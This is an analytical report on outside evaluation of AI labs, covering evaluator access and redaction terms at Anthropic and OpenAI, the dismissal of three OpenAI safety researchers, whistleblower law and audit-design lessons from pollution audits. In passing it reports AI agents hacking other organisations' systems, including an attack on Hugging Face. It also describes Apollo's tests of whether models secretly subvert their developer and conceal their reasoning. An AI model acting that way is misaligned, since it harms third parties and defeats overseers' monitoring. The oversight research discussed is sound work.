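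SecureBio was in the lowest tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and had already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Faculty, the Accenture business, was also starting work, but the parties were still settling its access and reporting terms in the autumn.

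Probation is sensible for a company that is about to show outsiders its most sensitive systems, but it means that an evaluator writes its first reports knowing that Anthropic will decide whether to promote it. Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. The lowest tier does not meet the publication condition, and Accenture, as a paid contractor, has trouble meeting the condition on financial independence.

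Anthropic compared METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but regulators send examiners to banks, whereas Anthropic invited METR. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), published by the conservative outlet *The Blaze*, criticised the choice. Citing the *New York Post*, it pointed out that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague. The article offers no evidence that this friendship has influenced METR's work, but a regulator choosing an examiner would normally want to know about it.

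The same article describes a separate agreement from September for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations' systems. METR would initially spend eight weeks on this, compared with the two days OpenAI's investigators had started with. Anthropic also allowed METR to continue for as long as METR thought necessary.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations it called "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own scope and terms. OpenAI said it would share materials as each project required, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, and let evaluators talk to the relevant researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It linked the programme to the promise of independent assessments it made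 in a recent White House accord.

Apollo published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports on whether models could secretly work against their developer. They will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training didn't reward subversion.
- Demanding tests don't provoke it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

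Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

OpenAI controls conversations with employees more tightly. It approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that part of a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose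 the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions.

This rule stops an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact. OpenAI also has some reason to answer, because a public refusal would be awkward. But the company learns from each request for attestation what its staff have been saying, and perhaps who said it. An employee with bad news might keep quiet, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

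METR's project covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, examine versions of the model and records of its behaviour, and look for failures that OpenAI's monitoring missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

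Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access and learn how test results influence decisions to release models.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the prospect of a sale at that price would be a large secondary interest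 for any evaluator's owners.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and critics said the November terms fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio) that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. She added that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots.

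Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. Mowshowitz objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is where an ordinary audit would start.

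Two of the dismissed researchers had firsthand knowledge of the arrangements. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised more. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Both men had a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their descriptions.

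OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for important safety claims.

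OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting with limited projects, since an evaluator with a clear question and the right data may learn more than one that browses internal messages without a clear aim. But Altman promised something else, and the company hasn't delivered it by the ordinary meaning of his words. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had announced much broader access for METR a month earlier without any standards. The programme is still better than OpenAI's earlier arrangements, and Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators despite his criticism.

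### The terms side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that public accounts don't settle the point. Most evaluators other than METR haven't disclosed whether they receive a fee for these projects. Apollo's general policy is to charge a market rate.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Whom it may speak to | Who approves publication | Are redactions disclosed? |
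|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | No fee; free credits from OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Researchers it asked to meet; spoke with nine | Evaluators publish after OpenAI's redactions | Yes, if important to the conclusions |
| OpenAI: summer monitoring test | Unknown who proposed it; OpenAI granted access | No fee for METR; Redwood unknown | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | Evaluators publish a broad summary after OpenAI's redactions | Not independently |
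| Anthropic: METR, top tier | Anthropic | No fee | Roughly what its risk teams see, with three exceptions | Employees, much as a colleague would | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Anthropic: SecureBio, lowest tier | Anthropic | Unknown | Material for one chapter of a risk report; details unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
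| OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI | Unknown | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Approved staff; others through OpenAI | Apollo publishes after OpenAI's redactions | Yes, with their effect on conclusions |
| OpenAI: METR | OpenAI | No fee | Models and records from one training run | Unknown | METR publishes after OpenAI's redactions | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI | Unknown | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Approved researchers | Transluce publishes after OpenAI's redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice |
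| OpenAI: Goodfire | OpenAI | Unknown | Internal models and systems; details unknown | Unknown | Goodfire publishes some findings after OpenAI's redactions | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice |

The labs have given up more control over evaluators' conclusions than over the choice of evaluators. METR can now contradict Anthropic in public, but Anthropic still chose to give on-site access to METR rather than to a harsher or less familiar critic.

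### What METR published about Anthropic

METR used that freedom on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the tiers, when it published its review of the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

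METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR couldn't show readers the examples, but it could tell them how the examples affected its assessment, which is much more useful than saying only that some were withheld.

The review is weak evidence about the new top tier, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before it received employee-like access, and because the main conclusion was somewhat reassuring for Anthropic. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would respond if METR judged the risk to be high just before a major launch.

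A much larger test of redaction came on November 5, when METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Anthropic had given METR internal data over about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

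Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal staff surveys and documents about research done by AI. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a broad range of topics, except particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers met METR frequently and spent a lot of time gathering data for the evaluators.

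In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR could disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its conclusions depended on what was missing. NDTV reported that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could explain its estimates, about which METR's staff had some disagreements.

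Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

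Both reasons are plausible, and they would justify the same cuts. If a technique makes Anthropic's research faster, publishing it could increase the danger METR was measuring and also help Anthropic's competitors. An outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic would have removed if safety had been its only concern. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. News that its research had doubled in speed might worry regulators but please investors, so it's hard to say whether the published finding helped or hurt the company.

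McCandlish said that this study was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the narrower redaction categories it announced in October. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress could subpoena the unredacted acceleration report, which would require no concession from the lab.

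## What happens to employees and outside critics who speak up?

An evaluator can only ask for records it has reason to think exist. Employees know which tests failed and whose warnings managers ignored, so one candid conversation can tell an evaluator where to look.

Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 that two employees had warned executives, months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. An outsider who read only the agents' transcripts would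 have had no reason to ask about the employees' warnings.

When a lab punishes one employee for talking to outsiders, its other employees have more reason to think they will be punished for speaking candidly, and they stand to lose a salary and often shares. Those who still talk freely to evaluators will tend to be the people with the least to criticise, so even honest answers could give too favourable a view of the lab.

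### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. Advanced AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" to check what a model is planning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged labs to preserve this ability, called monitorability. Wang was a co-author. Balesni had earlier helped found Apollo Research. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees endorsed pacing in a petition in July 2026.

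That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking labs not to build models that reason at length without writing down their steps. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

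Greenblatt was also investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that work. Korbak messaged him on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Both employees therefore had work reasons to talk to a man who was investigating their employer and campaigning about the design of its models.

On September 1 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The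 Information*, and METR has since hired him.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on October 1. The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons and never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* sets out the different reasons.

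| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

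On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to *The Information* and pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They also wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, stop making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

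OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter about monitorability and said it remained committed to embedding evaluators.

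OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself a problem.

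### Were the dismissals justified?

OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rules the three broke. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a serious breach or used a minor one as a pretext.

Some evidence favours OpenAI. When employees use disappearing messages with an outsider, their employer can't later check what they shared, even if they did it for ordinary security reasons, as Korbak says he did. The company also faces threats from insiders. On October 13 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charges don't concern the three researchers, but they help explain why a security team might be quick to suspect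 colleagues.

OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI had simply wanted to punish dissent, it could have acted against any of the hundreds of petition signatories.

But the dismissals removed three people who were central to OpenAI's disputes over monitorability and outside access. Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's explanations are also hard to reconcile. Wang says she was given only one reason, and that reason needs more explanation if the company had no problem with her access to the executive's inbox. OpenAI may have objected to what she did with the access, but it hasn't said so publicly.

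Neither side's denial is strong evidence. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated and an employee who had leaked would both have strong incentives not to admit it. Both sides may also be sincere, if the three researchers broke rules they didn't know about or that OpenAI had only just begun to enforce. Balesni said part of him wished it were just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

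OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He has also claimed that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. These two disputed cases make it reasonable to ask OpenAI for more than a general denial, though they don't prove a policy of retaliation.

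In a letter to OpenAI, the House Democrats asked for much of the missing information. Their 11 sets of questions included what the three had shared and with whom, why this was a reason for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of November 13.

### Are their colleagues afraid?

Even fair dismissals can have a chilling effect. An employee who can't tell what the three dismissed employees did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and may decide to say nothing to evaluators. If OpenAI had good reasons, explaining them would reassure colleagues who had done nothing similar. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are understandable reasons for OpenAI not to explain, but employees are still left uncertain about what is safe to say.

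There is little direct evidence that employees are afraid to speak up. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues "are afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns, but his account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI hadn't commented on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's job in public. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of how many asked to speak to evaluators before and after October.

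The fear is still plausible, because the researchers in Kempner's survey changed their work even though none had lost a grant, while OpenAI's employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs. Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI's November terms for Apollo partly meet the letter's request for clear rules, since employees on the approved list know they may talk.

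Mowshowitz argues that general statements supporting openness can't undo the damage, because OpenAI would make them whether or not it meant them. Employees would learn more from watching a colleague criticise the company to an evaluator and then get promoted.

An employee who helps outsiders publish a candid report may also encourage people at other labs to speak up. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, told the *Wall Street Journal* that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. He resigned days later with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

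### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until 2024, OpenAI also had financial leverage over former employees, whom it could no longer dismiss. Departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested equity. This was a stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay, and for some it was worth far more than their salary.

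Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The agreements became public the next month and OpenAI withdrew the policy. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but the threat of losing equity could still have kept people quiet, and OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out against those who signed and stayed silent.

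Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Contracts that keep employees from talking to regulators are much harder to defend than those that keep them from talking to newspapers, which are common in business.

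Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He wrote that Anthropic was removing the clauses, that former employees were free to disclose them, and that the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. Unlike OpenAI's policy, these clauses weren't known to put equity that people had already earned at risk.

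### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A lawsuit can take up a lot of an outside critic's time and money, even though a lab can't take away their job or shares. In October 2025 Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena ordering him to hand over his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Other nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure, including the Midas Project, also received subpoenas.

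OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the restructuring. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode.

Companies in a lawsuit routinely subpoena people outside the case, and a secret payment from Musk would have been relevant. That explains a request for Encode's funding records better than it explains a request for messages about a state law. The demand might have come from a company trying to intimidate its critics or from one with overzealous lawyers, but answering it would burden a group with three staff equally in either case.

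Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem right and that saying so might put his career at risk. Less senior colleagues might not have thought the risk was worth taking.

### What California law protects

California's SB 53, the state's main law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and added to existing protection for whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law's coverage depends on who makes a report, what they report and who receives it.

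| | Any employee | "Covered" employees |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Anyone with an employment contract under California law | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A violation of the law, including SB 53 itself | Also a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law |
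| Who may receive the report | A government agency or public inquiry; a manager; a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The state attorney general; a federal authority; a manager; a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |

In either case, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. The term "covered" probably includes most people who work on safety, but a court may have to decide.

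California sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025), there must be a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI fears that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can protect a report of danger to a single person.

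Neither list of recipients includes private evaluators. Suppose an engineer finds that her company has switched off part of its monitoring for a month, although it promised in its published safety framework to keep it running. If she tells the attorney general, the law protects her, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. If she tells only METR, she seems to have no protection under the Act. The same would presumably be true if she told METR's embedded staff at Anthropic, who aren't Anthropic employees.

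An employee may be unable to safely report a danger to the people most likely to understand it. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and the Institute notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The law doesn't protect evaluators, so a lab could cut off one that had reported it to the state. The law also leaves out contractors, who often test models' safeguards.

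Korbak and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed, probably counted as covered employees under SB 53, and both say they raised concerns inside the company. If they told a manager that the loss of monitorability posed a specific and substantial danger, and had reasonable cause to think so, the law might protect that report, but it wouldn't protect their messages to Greenblatt.

In a lawsuit, an employee would first have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would have to produce the details it has so far kept private. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees, which are a stronger deterrent than the state's fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The maximum fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500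 million in revenue, the size at which SB 53's strictest duties begin.

### The labs' own whistleblowing policies

In June 2024, current and former employees of leading labs published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety staff, though both were internal to the company.

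SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception that keeps a report from any officer or director accused in it. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their report. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore follow the rules and still have no legal claim if the company identified and punished them.

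OpenAI has updated its whistleblowing policy, following similar steps by Anthropic. The Information judged that OpenAI had gone further than Anthropic. Both companies had earlier lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. Some labs have been reluctant to publish their policies. When the Berlin-based AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigned for labs to publish them, one company, which the group hasn't named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

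For an evaluator, a lab's rules on speaking to outsiders may matter more than its hotline. An Anthropic employee who answers METR's questions, or an OpenAI employee on Apollo's approved list, is following company policy, and that protects them better than SB 53 would for the same conversation. But Anthropic excludes model architectures from these conversations because it considers the risk of a leak too high, so an employee worried about a design like Astra's couldn't describe it to METR.

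## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A lab can let its staff speak freely to auditors and still choose auditors who won't ask hard questions. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no audit market in which the audited party didn't hire its auditor directly when they wrote *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study of pollution audits in India. An auditor hired this way has a reason to be lenient, because the client can hire someone else next year.

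### Shopping for opinions

A company can also consult several auditors and publish only the most favourable report, a practice known as opinion shopping. This misleads readers even if every auditor is honest.

Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 70 out of 100. Three auditors test it independently. None of them is biased, but each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of scores would fall between 60 and 80. Each auditor's score is 70 + 10*Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the lab publishes only the highest score, the average published score is

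70 + 10 × E[max(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, *Z*₃)]

The largest of three such draws is 3/(2√π) on average, or about 0.85. The published score therefore averages about 78.5, which is 0.85 standard deviations too high. The exaggeration grows as the lab consults more auditors. In the last column of the table, the lab needs a score of 80 to pass.

| Auditors consulted | Average exaggeration, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one score reaches 80 |
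|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

Real auditors may share methods or test questions. Their errors would then be correlated, and the lab would gain less by shopping around. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of three scores would be about 6 points too high instead of 8.5.

This bias would disappear if the lab had to register every audit before it began and publish every result. Readers could then average the three scores, and the average would have a standard deviation of only 5.8 points. But the rule wouldn't help if the lab already knew which auditor was lenient, because it could commission a single audit from that auditor and publish it in full. To prevent that, someone other than the lab has to choose the auditor.

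### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of this idea comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor, whom the plant hired and paid. As safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

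Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules with four parts:

- Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
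- Central payment. A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Back-checks. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Incentive pay, in the second year only. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

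The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Suspiciously, about 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

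Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so better auditors moving to the new system can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

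The new rules reduced average pollution from the plants by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That wording overstates the evidence that air pollution fell.

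How the regulator penalized plants helps explain why the dirtiest ones reacted most. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small breach, but it took one of these steps in more than 70% of its actions against plants polluting at more than ten times the limit. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the audits, more honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

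The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They combined them because the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money. Without random assignment, auditors who are checked still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would want to hire lenient ones. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. When incentive pay began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although something else could have changed at the same time.

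The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that two years might be too short to reveal some problems, such as collusion between auditors and the colleges checking them.

Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that funded the evaluation, software has assigned auditors at random since 2015, at a fixed fee. But by 2019 the regulator still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks, and officials were reading through the reports instead. Nobody has tested this partial version, which Gujarat still uses. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but kept their old rules.

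An AI regulator could copy back-checks for some kinds of work by having a second team rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, much as the colleges repeated pollution readings. But nobody has an instrument that measures whether a lab is right to call its overall risk low. Planting faults would be a partial substitute. The economist David Rahman has proposed, in theoretical work that Duflo and colleagues cite, that an employer should sometimes change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. Under a regulator's supervision, a lab could train a copy of a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who missed it would earn less.

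Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because only a handful of organisations can examine a leading lab in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Each of these organisations would need months to learn how a lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages, sold them to investors and paid the agencies to rate them. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if someone at an agency thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The US government had certified these agencies. But an agency that refused a bank lost market share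 immediately, while penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened its survival.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that business interests distorted the ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex loan packages more accurately than the team that issued the ratings and dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. The two agencies may also have used different methods, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap was larger when more business was at stake.

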